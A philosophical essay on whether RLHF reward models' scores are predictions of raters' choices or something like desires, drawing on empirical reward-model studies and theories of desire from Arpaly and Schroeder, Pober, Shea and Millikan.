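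Beliefs about the AI system's abilities also affect choices. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but in one the car saved time in ways that would be dangerous if it made a mistake. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. In the final analysis of 138 people, those who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious driving than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used only answers people gave with extreme confidence.

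Dandekar and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups presumably cared about speed and safety to much the same degree but expected different things of the car. Reward models trained on each group's choices would make different predictions, and both sets of predictions could be accurate for their own raters. It is therefore safer to read the score as a prediction of what these raters would choose than as a measure of what they value.

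### One score for many raters

A lead of 0.41 for A can arise in two ways. Every rater might choose A six times in ten, or six raters in ten might always choose A while the other four always choose B. The score is the same in both cases, although anyone who wanted to please a particular rater would need to know which case applied. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues treated such differences as hidden context, which affects people's choices but is missing from the data a reward model receives.

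Later methods record who made each choice. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's scores into a shared part and a personal part. In a test with 60 invented users who had conflicting tastes, a single shared score predicted held-out choices only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while personal scores reached 91%. On two datasets of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment, the personal parts brought no reliable improvement.

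The people in these datasets may have mostly agreed, apart from noise, or they may have differed in ways the method couldn't detect. Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data and recovered it, but they caution that this doesn't rule out weaker preferences or ones of another form. On Community Alignment, their shared score was 3 percentage points more accurate than the reward model they started from, and it was about as accurate for people whose choices it hadn't learned from. When a prediction of what raters generally prefer also holds for new raters, it is harder to distinguish from a judgment of quality.

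### Changing the rater

If Nadia's ranking of soups is a belief about what Tom likes, it should change when Ana takes his place at lunch, but not if it is Nadia's own preference. The equivalent test for a reward model is to change the rater and see whether the scores change to match the new rater's preferences.

The test can mislead in both directions. Nadia might fail to adjust her ranking only because she knows nothing about Ana. And a ranking that does adjust could still express a desire, since a host who wants every guest to enjoy the meal will serve Tom and Ana different soups. So a score that changes with the rater is evidence against a fixed preference for certain answers, but not against a wish to please.

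Researchers can't run the test on an ordinary reward model as it stands, because the model's input includes no description of a rater. They can add one to the input or train on different people's ratings.

Elle tried the first approach on seven open reward models from 2023, using prompts to try to steer them towards the views of particular social groups. The models' scores matched some groups' answers to opinion surveys better than others', and the ranking of groups by how well they matched was fairly similar from model to model (average rank correlation 0.67). Elle found no evidence that the prompts could steer the models away from these biases.

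Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested newer reward models on 2,830 questions from different users. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's own criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. With no information about the user, no reward model picked the answer that met the criteria more than 76% of the time. Ma and colleagues attribute the well-above-chance result to an overlap between what one user wants and what people want in general. The answers that met the criteria were also slightly better in general quality. Human annotators rated them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others.

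Adding information about a user's past questions to the input made the reward models less accurate, though it should have helped if they were predicting that particular user's choice. But when a separate model first turned this history into a list of things the user would probably want, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did better than before. They could apply a list of criteria but struggled to infer one from a person's history. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with training, where the models had seen only prompts and responses. If they are right, the models resemble Nadia when she has no experience of ordering for Ana, and their failure to adjust doesn't show that they have tastes of their own.

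General-purpose language models seem to handle descriptions of a user's preferences better. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that, in preliminary experiments, OpenAI's o3 judged responses more accurately when its prompt described the user's preferences. But o3 was following instructions to act as a judge and had not been trained on comparisons to give scores. The task is also hard for people. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained annotators agreed only moderately about the quality of personalized answers, and reward models' scores correlated only at about 0.3 with the human ratings. Like Nadia, these annotators were judging on behalf of someone else.

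The second approach is to change the people whose choices the model learns from, and OpenAI researchers have come close to it. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that had learned from two groups, one similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other made up of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. For each reward model, they used reinforcement learning to search for a written rubric that would lead a language model to make the same choices. The rubric for the ordinary users' model rewarded concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" appeared, and a confident tone that accepted the user's premise. The rubric for the experts' model rewarded short, direct answers and penalized invented details.

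The scores did change with the raters, as beliefs about them should. However, the two populations had also compared different responses to different prompts, and Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics reflect both differences. Giving both populations the same pairs would fix that, but a deeper problem would remain. A reward model that learned from different raters might have acquired different tastes of its own, just as children who grow up in different families come to like different food. A better test is therefore to describe a new rater to a model whose weights stay the same, although this is the test that ordinary reward models are least equipped for.

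### Reward models that write out their reasons

Reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge seem to offer a more direct way to find out what their scores mean. *RM-R1* (2025) calls them reasoning-enhanced reward models and contrasts them with scalar ones, which output only a number. Much of what developers ask them to write is about quality. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) instructs the model to define rubrics, evaluate each response against them and assign a "quality score" from 0 to 10, and does not ask it what raters would choose.

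*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) prompts its model to pick which response "is preferred", but also instructs it to avoid common biases, such as being swayed by a response's length. If raters favour long answers, a model meant only to predict their choices should use that fact. The instruction makes sense if developers want a judgment of quality and regard the raters' taste for length as a flaw in the evidence.

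However, according to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), reward models that write text are trained mainly to match the human label, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A model that noticed A's mistake about the opening time and chose B would get 0 if the rater had chosen A. The paper addresses the opposite case, in which a model reaches the right verdict by faulty reasoning, and proposes making the reward depend on how well the model's reasons match human ones. *R-Align* (2026) uses a second model to compare the reasons with a human expert's, in case a correct verdict was only a lucky guess. Both methods still train the model to match human judgment, but they use people's reasons as well as their choices.

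So a reward model can write about quality even though its developers judge it by how well it matches what people think. Similarly, when Nadia orders for Tom, she might say, "The coriander soup is better here." People often talk about someone else's taste this way, and we can tell whose taste they mean by what would make them take the remark back. The wording of a reward model's reasons is therefore weak evidence of whether it is judging quality or predicting what people think. Even if the text does express the model's own judgment that an answer is good, that judgment may not be a desire, though some philosophers think such judgments can be.

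### Ten reward models and every possible word

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for values in reward models' scores. They tested ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary (tokens are words or pieces of text, such as parts of words) as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and the Llama 3 vocabulary about 128,000. One Gemma-based model gave some of its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope".

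Some of the patterns were hard to explain as raters' preferences. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after adjusting for how positive the words were. Two of the ten models showed this effect for the question about the "best" thing ever, five for the "greatest" and eight for the "worst".

The same study compared the scores with rankings from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. People put "Universe" first, and the models put it around 320th on average. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th in the models'. Christian and colleagues suggest this lower placement may be an unintended result of training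 models to avoid harmful answers.

These discrepancies are troubling because developers use reward models to guide other models, but they are weak evidence that reward models have false beliefs about raters. The website's users were volunteers who saw pictures of the items and gave their own rankings, not the raters the models had learned from. And the models may agree with one another more than with the volunteers because the models learned from similar data.

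In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced some of the differences between reward models to the language models they were built on. They gave the ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing ever and half about the worst, and compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with "agency" (the pursuit of individual goals) or "communion" (relationships with others). For the greatest thing ever, Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "love" higher, a medium-sized difference (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The difference reversed for the worst thing ever.

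The Llama-based models favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. The ten answers that the Llama-based models scored highest still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

The original language models showed the same difference before anyone had turned them into reward models. In their predictions of the next word, Llama gave agency words a higher rank and Gemma gave communion words a higher one. Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. If we solve the formula for the trained policy for r, we get

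r(x, y) = c(x) + β · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x))

which is the reward that would turn model π₁ into model π₂. They adjusted it so that words neither model would use didn't dominate. For the change from a small Gemma to a small Llama, "Freedom" had the highest reward of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest. No rater played any part in this calculation, so a number can have the mathematical form of a reward without being about raters at all.

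To see how long the bias lasts, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In further runs, changing the source of the comparisons made little difference, but using more of them helped. The two models came close together after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. They trained only a small set of added weights in these experiments, so training the whole network might have closed more of the gap.

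### A false belief, a value, or neither

The changed-rater test gives some support to the claim that Llama-based reward models value freedom and Gemma-based ones value love, since the bias persisted when one set of comparisons was replaced with another. But the two sets weren't chosen because their raters disagreed about love and freedom, so the raters' preferences on those subjects may not have differed enough to change an accurate predictor's scores.

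The way the gap shrank fits a false belief better. Imagine two forecasters who have to predict how often raters will choose "love" over "freedom". One starts as if she had already seen 8 out of 10 votes go to "love", and the other as if he had seen 2 out of 10. After 100 real votes that split evenly, their forecasts are 53% and 47%. If they never see a relevant vote, their forecasts stay at 80% and 20%. Few comparisons of chatbot replies are likely to bear on what the greatest thing ever is, which might explain why some of the gap remained. On this account, the two reward models make different predictions about the same raters, so at least one of them is wrong. Christian and colleagues didn't put the question to raters, so we can't tell which.

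The origin of the bias complicates this account. Before preference training, the language model predicted text, so when it predicted "freedom" as the answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, it was predicting what people write. The bias seems to be more than a habit of using certain words, since the pattern reverses for the worst thing ever. It may be a rough record of opinions in the text each language model learned from, which preference training then adjusts to predict a different group of people. Nadia would be doing something similar if she had learned to buy lunch for her brother and began with his tastes when she met Tom. She would get some of Tom's orders wrong, but that wouldn't mean she shared her brother's tastes.

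So the bias starts out as neither a belief about raters nor a value. Once developers judge the score by how well it predicts raters' choices, the bias becomes a prediction error wherever raters would choose differently. To show that the bias was a value, we would need a system that correctly predicted that raters would choose "love" and still scored "freedom" higher. A scalar reward model can't show this, because its one number has to serve as both its prediction and its judgment of quality. A reward model that writes text could give separate answers about which response these raters would choose and which is better. If the two answers consistently differed, the second would be more than a prediction of those raters' choices, though it could still be a belief about quality rather than a value.

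## Theories on which a prediction can itself be a desire

Several philosophers and neuroscientists reject the step from "it is a prediction" to "it is not a desire". With that step, one could argue that a reward model's score can't be a desire, because it predicts what raters will choose, and predictions are true or false while desires are neither. Some of these writers think that to want something is to expect a reward from it. Others think it is to believe that the thing is good or that there is reason to bring it about. On another theory, about the brain, an animal moves by predicting its own movements. These writers mostly had people and animals in mind, so applying their theories to a reward model takes further reasoning, especially if nobody has yet connected the model to a policy.

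### Treating something as a reward

The most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), ties desire to action. On this theory, wanting tea means being disposed to do whatever you believe will get you tea. Smith holds a version of it. Warren Quinn objected with the case of a man who switches on every radio he comes across, gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. The man is disposed to turn radios on, but he doesn't seem to want them on.

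Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder offer an alternative theory, on which to desire P is for your reward-learning system to treat P as a reward. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains this theory in detail before revising it. "Reward" here is a technical term for whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. The system tracks how much reward the animal is receiving now and how much it can expect in the next moment. If more arrives than expected, a positive learning signal makes the animal more likely to repeat what it just did. If less arrives, the signal is negative.

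In one of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back to match a partner's step, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he desired the smile or something it stood for, such as approval.

Their best argument compares desire to water. People identify water by its familiar effects, and chemists find out what has those effects. Desire's familiar effects include action, pleasure and certain patterns of attention, and Schroeder argues that a single structure in the brain, the reward system that releases dopamine, causes them all. He concludes that desire is that system's readiness to learn from P, and that the effects usually accompany desire but aren't part of it. On this view, a desire can exist without some of these effects. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, cites an experiment in which heroin addicts pressed a lever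 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that they rated as worthless. They seem to have wanted the dose without enjoying it.

The main objection is that the theory leaves out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory would let a creature desire sunny days without feeling good about the sun or bad about clouds, and without being moved to do anything about either. Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers can't act at all and still seem to want sunshine, but that may be because they delight in it and dread storms. If they lacked those feelings too, it is hard to see why any state of theirs would count as a desire. *What desires are, and are not* argues that Arpaly and Schroeder have found neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition for desire, and that desire is better characterized by a cluster of criteria, none of them essential.

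In everyday speech, a reward is something people deserve or knowingly work for, as a review of Schroeder's earlier book *Three Faces of Desire* points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If the technical term means something else, a discovery about reward in the technical sense may not be a discovery about desire.

A theory that requires neither movement nor feeling is the kind most favourable to machines, and Tan uses it to argue that some of them could have desires. But it doesn't favour a reward model by itself, because a reward model doesn't learn from rewards. Its training algorithm already has the right answer for every pair, the rater's choice. By contrast, the smile indicates to Juan's brain that a step went well, but not which other step would have gone better.

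Training strengthens whatever led to a correct prediction, so one could stretch the theory and count a correct prediction as the reward model's reward. The model would then desire to predict raters correctly. A forecaster might have the same desire, and it would give the forecaster no reason to hope that anyone writes A.

### Expecting a reward

Pober also ties desire to the reward system, but to expecting a reward rather than receiving one. In Pober's examples, Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child, buys one as an adult with his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, it seems that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer hadn't wanted a Milky Way for years, though most people would say the opposite.

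Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober accepts that they could say this, and bases the argument mainly on timing.

In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, their dopamine neurons fired more strongly when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons responded to the light and no longer to the juice, because the monkeys already expected it. A desire for juice has to move a monkey to press the lever before the juice arrives, and the expectation is active early enough to do this, unlike a state that becomes active only on arrival. Pober concludes that to desire P is to expect, through one's reward system, that P will be rewarding. On this view, the lasting desire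 is the system's readiness to respond to cues for P, such as the light.

Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this option, arguing that predictions are true or false and desires are not. Pober replies using Bence Nanay's distinction between what a representation is about and what its owner does with it. Suppose I believe it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also want it to be. The belief and the desire have the same content, which tomorrow's weather will make true or false. If the day turns out grey, I should give up the belief, whereas the desire would give me a reason to switch on a machine that controlled the weather, if I had one. Beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit because of these different uses, so a state whose content can be false can still be a desire.

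I find this answer convincing, but it only removes an obstacle to counting predictions as desires. It doesn't show that any prediction is a desire, and most aren't. A person can expect rain on her wedding day without wanting it.

Addiction poses a harder problem for Pober. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, note that addicts can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, so they seem to want the drug without expecting reward from it. Pober can answer that an addict may believe the drug will disappoint her while her reward system still predicts far more reward than she will get. Arpaly and Schroeder accept this over-prediction, but they treat it as something that drives the addict in addition to her desire, and they conclude that she is less to blame for what she does. For Pober, the over-prediction is the desire, so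 their argument that she is less to blame fails.

However, the answer depends on a disputed account of how the brain works. The evidence for over-prediction comes from Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who don't think the brain structures involved compute expected or received reward at all. Pober acknowledges translating their findings into terms they don't use.

### Whose reward?

A reward model predicts other people's choices. It is called a reward model because its score later serves as a reward in the policy's training. So neither its name nor the fact that it makes predictions is enough to show that Pober's theory applies to it.

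When Nadia predicts that Tom will choose the coriander soup, she expects it to be rewarding for him, not for herself. Pober defines desire by what the organism's own reward system expects, so predictions about Tom's rewards don't count as Nadia's desires. A reward model's predictions about raters don't count as desires either, and the model has no reward system of its own whose predictions could count.

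Some algorithms for training a policy use another network, the critic, which is a better candidate. When the policy is partway through a response, the critic predicts the score that the finished response will get. Other algorithms manage without a critic, for example by comparing the scores of several responses to the same prompt. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the standard formula for the error in such a prediction:

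δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

V(s) is the future reward predicted in the present situation, r is the reward that comes next, and V(s′) is the reward predicted from then on. If a mouse hears a sound, expects nothing and then gets cheese worth 1, δ is 1, and the mouse learns to expect cheese after the sound.

Suppose the policy has written the first sentence of the warm reply to the nervous speaker, and the critic predicts a score of 1.5. The policy finishes the reply, and the reward model scores it at 2.1. If we treat the rest of the reply as one step and ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, δ is 2.1 + 0 − 1.5, or 0.6. The algorithm raises the critic's prediction for that opening and makes the policy more likely to continue it in the same way.

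This closely resembles the reward system that Arpaly, Schroeder and Pober describe. The error δ corresponds to the learning signal, the score to the reward received, and the critic's prediction to the reward expected. If desires are states of such a system, then on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory we would look for them in how the system treats the score when it arrives, and on Pober's we would look for them in the critic.

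| | Reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Which response raters will choose | The score the policy's response will get |
| What shows it to be wrong | Raters' choices | The reward model's scores |
| Whether it predicts a reward for the system it belongs to | No | Yes, if the policy and critic count as one system |

Developers can start the critic as a copy of the reward model. At first, the two networks have the same weights and would give any finished reply the same number. But the reward model's number is a forecast of human raters' choices, while the critic's is a forecast of the policy's own reward, because training will correct them against different targets. So even on Pober's theory, inspecting a network's weights would not be enough to tell whether it contained a desire.

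The critic still doesn't meet the requirements of Pober's argument, in which the monkey's expectation matters because it helps send the monkey to the lever. A critic's prediction also comes early enough, before the policy has finished writing, but it usually doesn't influence the next word. It only affects how the algorithm changes the policy afterwards. Once training ends, the policy can also write responses without the critic. Some other systems, such as programs that play board games, do choose their moves by comparing predicted values, so they are much more like the monkey.

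Tan attributes the desires to the actor (the policy) and the critic together, arguing that a system with both can represent things as rewards and so can plausibly have desires. This seems better than attributing them to the critic alone, because the combined system both expects rewards and acts to bring them about. Tan's view leaves open what the desires would be for. De Font-Reaulx argues that in people a reward signal is only evidence of something further, which he calls basic value, much as light on the retina is evidence of an object's distance. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, though no new reward signal has arrived. A person who knows that a drug or a button is producing the signal can discount it, as we discount an optical illusion.

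An ordinary critic can't discount a score in this way. If the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to replies full of exclamation marks, it is wrong about raters, but a critic that learns to expect those scores is correct. Any desire in the critic's predictions would therefore be for high scores, whether or not raters liked the replies that earned them. This makes the critic more like something that wants a score, while the reward model is more like a source of information about raters that the critic has no way to question.

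### Believing that something is good

A much older theory, which may go back to Socrates, defines desire without reference to rewards, as the belief that something is good. The best argument for it is that judging something to be good seems enough to motivate us. If I go to a parents' meeting because I judge that it would be good to go, it would be odd to add that I also needed a separate desire to go.

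David Lewis argued that the idea conflicts with decision theory. He considered the thesis that a rational person wants A exactly as much as she believes that A would be good. If V(A) is how much she wants A, and G is the proposition that A would be good, the thesis is that

V(A) = P(G)

In the decision theory he used, V(A) is the average value of the ways things could go if A is true, each weighted by its probability given A.

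For example, Nora thinks there is a 50% chance that she will go to the meeting and, independently, a 50% chance that going would be good. By the thesis, V(A) is 0.5. A reliable friend then tells her that she will go, or going would be good, or both. This rules out one of four equally likely cases, the one in which she stays at home and going would not have been good. Going would be good in two of the remaining three, so P(G) rises to about 0.67. But the news hasn't ruled out any case in which she goes, or changed the relative likelihood of those cases. Unless it also changes how much she values particular outcomes, V(A) stays at 0.5 and no longer equals P(G), so the thesis is false.

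Huw Price, and later Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek, replied to Lewis by defending other formulations of the thesis within decision theory. John Broome instead questioned whether the formal theory captures desire and goodness. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid Lewis's argument by saying that to desire something is for it to *appear* good, which is different from believing that it is good. All these views still face a puzzle about animals, since a rat wants to get away from a cat but probably has no idea of goodness.

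Gregory defends a version on which desires are beliefs about reasons, and T. M. Scanlon likewise holds that the desires that motivate us are judgments about what we have reason to do. One objection is that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. Gregory's definition of desire, as a state that gives a person a subjective reason to act, suggests an answer. If I believe that there is reason to visit my aunt, then from my point of view I have a reason to visit her. The belief therefore meets the definition of a desire to visit her, but it is still false if there is no such reason. One state can have both directions of fit without contradiction because they concern different things. As a belief, it has to match the facts about reasons, and as a desire, it is satisfied only if I visit her.

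Talking about reasons doesn't by itself avoid Lewis's arithmetic, because Nora's numbers would be the same if G were "there is reason to go". But a defender can deny that the strength of a desire equals the person's confidence that there is a reason. I can be certain that I have a reason to visit my aunt but think it is a weak one, and so want to visit her only slightly.

For a reward model, the important difference is between believing that raters prefer A and believing that there is reason to bring A about. When a warm reply gives the wrong opening time and most raters don't notice, raters prefer it, but there is good reason not to send it. Drawing a conclusion about reasons from the prediction requires a further premise, such as "there is reason to produce whatever raters prefer", and a Bradley–Terry score contains no such premise.

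Reward models that write out their reasoning come closer to having a desire on Gregory's view when they call one answer better than another. But a judgment about quality needn't be a judgment about what to bring about. A dog show judge can be sure that one poodle is a finer specimen than another without thinking there is any reason for there to be more poodles. The judgment that the policy *ought* to write A would be a closer match. If a reward model really believed that, and wasn't just producing words it had been trained to produce, then on this view it would have a desire even if it never trained a policy. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the view, but the absurdity may come mainly from supposing that the reward model believes anything.

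### Predictions that come true through action

Active inference is a theory on which some predictions produce movement. It belongs to a family of theories that treat the brain as a machine for reducing the difference between its predictions and its sensory input. The brain can do this by changing the prediction, as in perception, or by moving the animal so that the prediction comes true. As Yon and colleagues describe the view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects itself to press, and it expects to press because it expects not to be hungry in the future. On this view, the rat needs no separate desire for food, because its prediction that it will be fed resists revision and is enough to make it act.

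The view is attractive because a single principle would explain both how animals see and how they act. Its defenders accept that the result is a "desert landscape" with no goals or desires over and above predictions. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark wrote in 2020 that there is no essential difference between desires and predictions.

Shea (2013), in *Perception versus action*, grants that perception and action may use the same computations but argues that the states they use have different directions of fit. In perception, the brain adjusts its expectation until it matches the incoming signal, whereas in action a goal stays fixed while the animal changes the world. The two can be told apart in practice by checking whether an error can disappear without the animal doing anything, which is possible for an ordinary expectation but not for a goal. For example, when blood sugar is below the body's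 target, the animal has to eat because the target can't be revised.

That test also explains why animals don't stay in a dark room, where nothing happens and every prediction comes true. Sitting there wouldn't keep their blood sugar up. Shea allows that the difference between an expectation and a goal may be a matter of degree, with many states in between, but a theory that has states at the goal end still includes goals.

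Yon and colleagues add that one prediction can't easily serve as both a belief and a desire at the same time. For me to reach for a mug, the prediction that my hand is already on it has to outweigh the evidence that my hand is by my side. But in these models, giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. So while the prediction works as a desire, it can't also track where my hand is. People keep track of their hands as they reach, and correct the movement if something disturbs it. This suggests the brain has separate states for where the hand is and where it should be, at least at some level.

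Defenders of active inference can reply that their models already have separate states for belief and desire. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe agents whose beliefs are probabilities for the current state of the world, given what the agent has observed. The agent's desires, called "prior preferences", are probabilities for what it would like to observe. The agent can therefore represent that it is in one state while preferring an outcome that hasn't happened. One of these colleagues, Karl Friston, was among the three who in 2020 denied any essential difference between desires and predictions.

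The mathematics shows how the two sets of probabilities interact. In the version that Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, use, one of the quantities that an agent tries to keep low when choosing a plan π is

KL(Q(s | π) ‖ P*(s))

where Q(s | π) is how likely the agent thinks each state s is if it follows the plan, and P*(s) is its preference distribution. They call this quantity the risk. The agent also takes into account how much a plan would teach it about the world.

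Suppose that the rat's preference distribution gives "fed" a probability of 0.9 and "hungry" 0.1. The rat predicts that if it presses the lever, it will be fed with probability 0.8, and that if it doesn't, it will be fed with probability 0.1. The risk is then

pressing: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04

not pressing: 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76

so the rat presses. If the lever stops working, the rat should revise its prediction that pressing leads to food. It has no such reason to revise the 0.9, which was never an estimate of how often it gets fed.

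Torresan and colleagues also gave four agents the same navigation task on a grid but different preference distributions, with either strict or flexible goals, and with or without intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how the grid worked. Changing what an agent prefers can therefore change what it learns about the world, but the preferences and the predictions are still separate parts of the model.

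The preferences are still probabilities, and *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) even describes them as an attribute of the agent's beliefs, because they make preferred states less surprising in the agent's model. But calling P* a belief does not mean that it should be revised to fit the evidence, as Q should. The reply answers the objection to active inference by accepting what Shea says about the two kinds of state. Yon and colleagues had said that they would welcome a clear separation of this sort, though it would mean losing part of the promised unity. On this reply, a desire can have the mathematical form of a prediction, but predicting something does not by itself amount to wanting it.

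Something similar to P* does appear when developers train a policy. Let π* be the policy that would maximize the usual objective exactly, with Z as in the formula given earlier for that policy. Then, for each prompt,

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective means minimizing KL(π ‖ π*). The scores help to set the fixed distribution π*, and training brings the policy closer to it, much as the rat picks the plan whose predicted results come closest to its preferences.

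But in this comparison, the policy corresponds to the rat. A reward model on its own has no plans to compare and can't act to make its predictions come true. If raters don't choose as it predicted, the error remains until someone changes the score. By Shea's test, the score is therefore an expectation rather than a goal.

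## How the use of a score affects what it tells a system to do

Once developers connect a reward model to a training algorithm, its score helps change what a policy writes as well as predicting what raters prefer. Several philosophers hold that a representation gets its direction of fit from what a system does with it. If they are right, examining the reward model alone cannot reveal everything a score means, just as the wording of Anscombe's two lists cannot reveal which is which.

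### The hen and the bee

The best-known account of this kind, Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), starts from what she calls proper functions. Roughly, the proper function of a type of thing is what its members have done that explains why there continue to be more of them. For example, the eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping foreign matter out of the eye. Most blinks keep nothing out, but animals still blink because a few blinks do.

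On this account, one mechanism produces a representation and another, which philosophers often call the consumer, uses it. A representation is directive if its function is to guide the consumer to bring about what it represents, as a blueprint guides a builder. It is descriptive if the consumer's normal response to it works only when what it represents is true. For example, a man's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help him stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

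A hen that finds food calls to her chicks, and they run to her and eat. The call's function is to bring the chicks, so it is directive, with content like "come here and eat". But running to the hen feeds the chicks only if there is food beside her, so the call is also descriptive, with content like "there is food here". Millikan calls a representation with both kinds of content a pushmi-pullyu representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The honeybee's dance is another example. A bee that has found nectar dances in a way that varies with the nectar's location, and the other bees learn from the dance both where the nectar is and where to fly.

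Millikan thinks the hen's call is more primitive than either a report or a command, rather than a combination of the two. To act on a report that there is food over there, an animal also needs a goal, such as eating, and enough reasoning to combine the two. The chicks presumably need neither the goal nor the reasoning, because the call directly makes them run. Beliefs and desires would then have evolved later, as animals began to store facts they had no immediate use for and goals they didn't yet know how to reach.

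Human intentions may be a different kind of pushmi-pullyu representation, one that describes and directs the same thing. The hen's call describes food but directs the chicks' movements. When someone intends to be in Leeds on Friday, her intention leads her to go there and also describes where she will be, which she relies on when she makes other plans for that day.

A reward model often scores replies that nobody has seen before. Even though such a score is new, it can take its function from the mechanism that produces it. Millikan gives the similar example of a chameleon, whose skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because that is what the colour-changing mechanism is for.

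### Shea's two definitions

Many systems don't divide clearly into a part that produces a representation and a part that consumes it. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) therefore starts instead from a system's task functions. These are, roughly, outcomes that the system achieves in varied circumstances and that a process such as evolution or learning has stabilized. For a rat, they might include reaching food.

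Let R be a state inside the system and C a condition that R carries information about. In plain words, the definitions are:

- R has the directive content "produce C" if R's producing C helps to explain how the system performs its task functions.
- R has the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's obtaining when R occurs helps to explain this, in a way that doesn't depend on R's having produced C.

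The definition of descriptive content needs its last clause because an animal regularly gets sugar after being in a state that makes it get sugar. Without the clause, every successful command would also count as a report that somebody will carry it out.

A command can still acquire descriptive content if it is also used for a second purpose. When the brain commands the right arm to rise, the command also makes muscles in the legs and pelvis tense to keep the body balanced, before any sensation from the arm arrives. Tensing them helps only if the arm does go up. It would help just as much if the signal had merely detected that the arm was about to rise, so the explanation of why tensing helps doesn't depend on the signal causing the movement. On Shea's account, the command therefore has two contents, "raise the arm" and "the arm is going up".

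Shea bases the distinction between descriptive and directive states on what explains the system's success. Shea agrees that a simpler test, which calls a state descriptive if the world causes it and directive if it causes behaviour, often gives the right answer. That test would not help with a reward model, because a text always causes the score and the score nearly always causes something.

### One score in three uses

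Suppose again that a reward model scores A, the warm reply to the nervous speaker, at 2.1 and B, the blunt one, at 0.4. If developers use these scores to measure held-out accuracy, a test program records a hit if the rater chose A and a miss if the rater chose B. Recording the result doesn't bring A about, so in this use the score has no directive content about A.

The test doesn't give the score descriptive content either. The program only has to count hits and misses correctly, and it can do that equally well when the score mispredicts the rater's choice. Similarly, a technician checking a thermometer in ice water relies on the ice, not the thermometer, to know the temperature. The score was already a prediction before the test because developers trained the network to predict raters' choices, and the test checks that prediction without relying on it.

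A program that filters a dataset keeps the higher-scoring of two replies to each prompt and deletes the other, so that developers end up with replies that people like. When reply A scores higher, keeping it serves that purpose only if raters do prefer A, and the filter does nothing to make them prefer it. By Shea's definition, the score therefore has the descriptive content "raters prefer A". The score also leads the program to keep A, which suggests the directive content "keep A".

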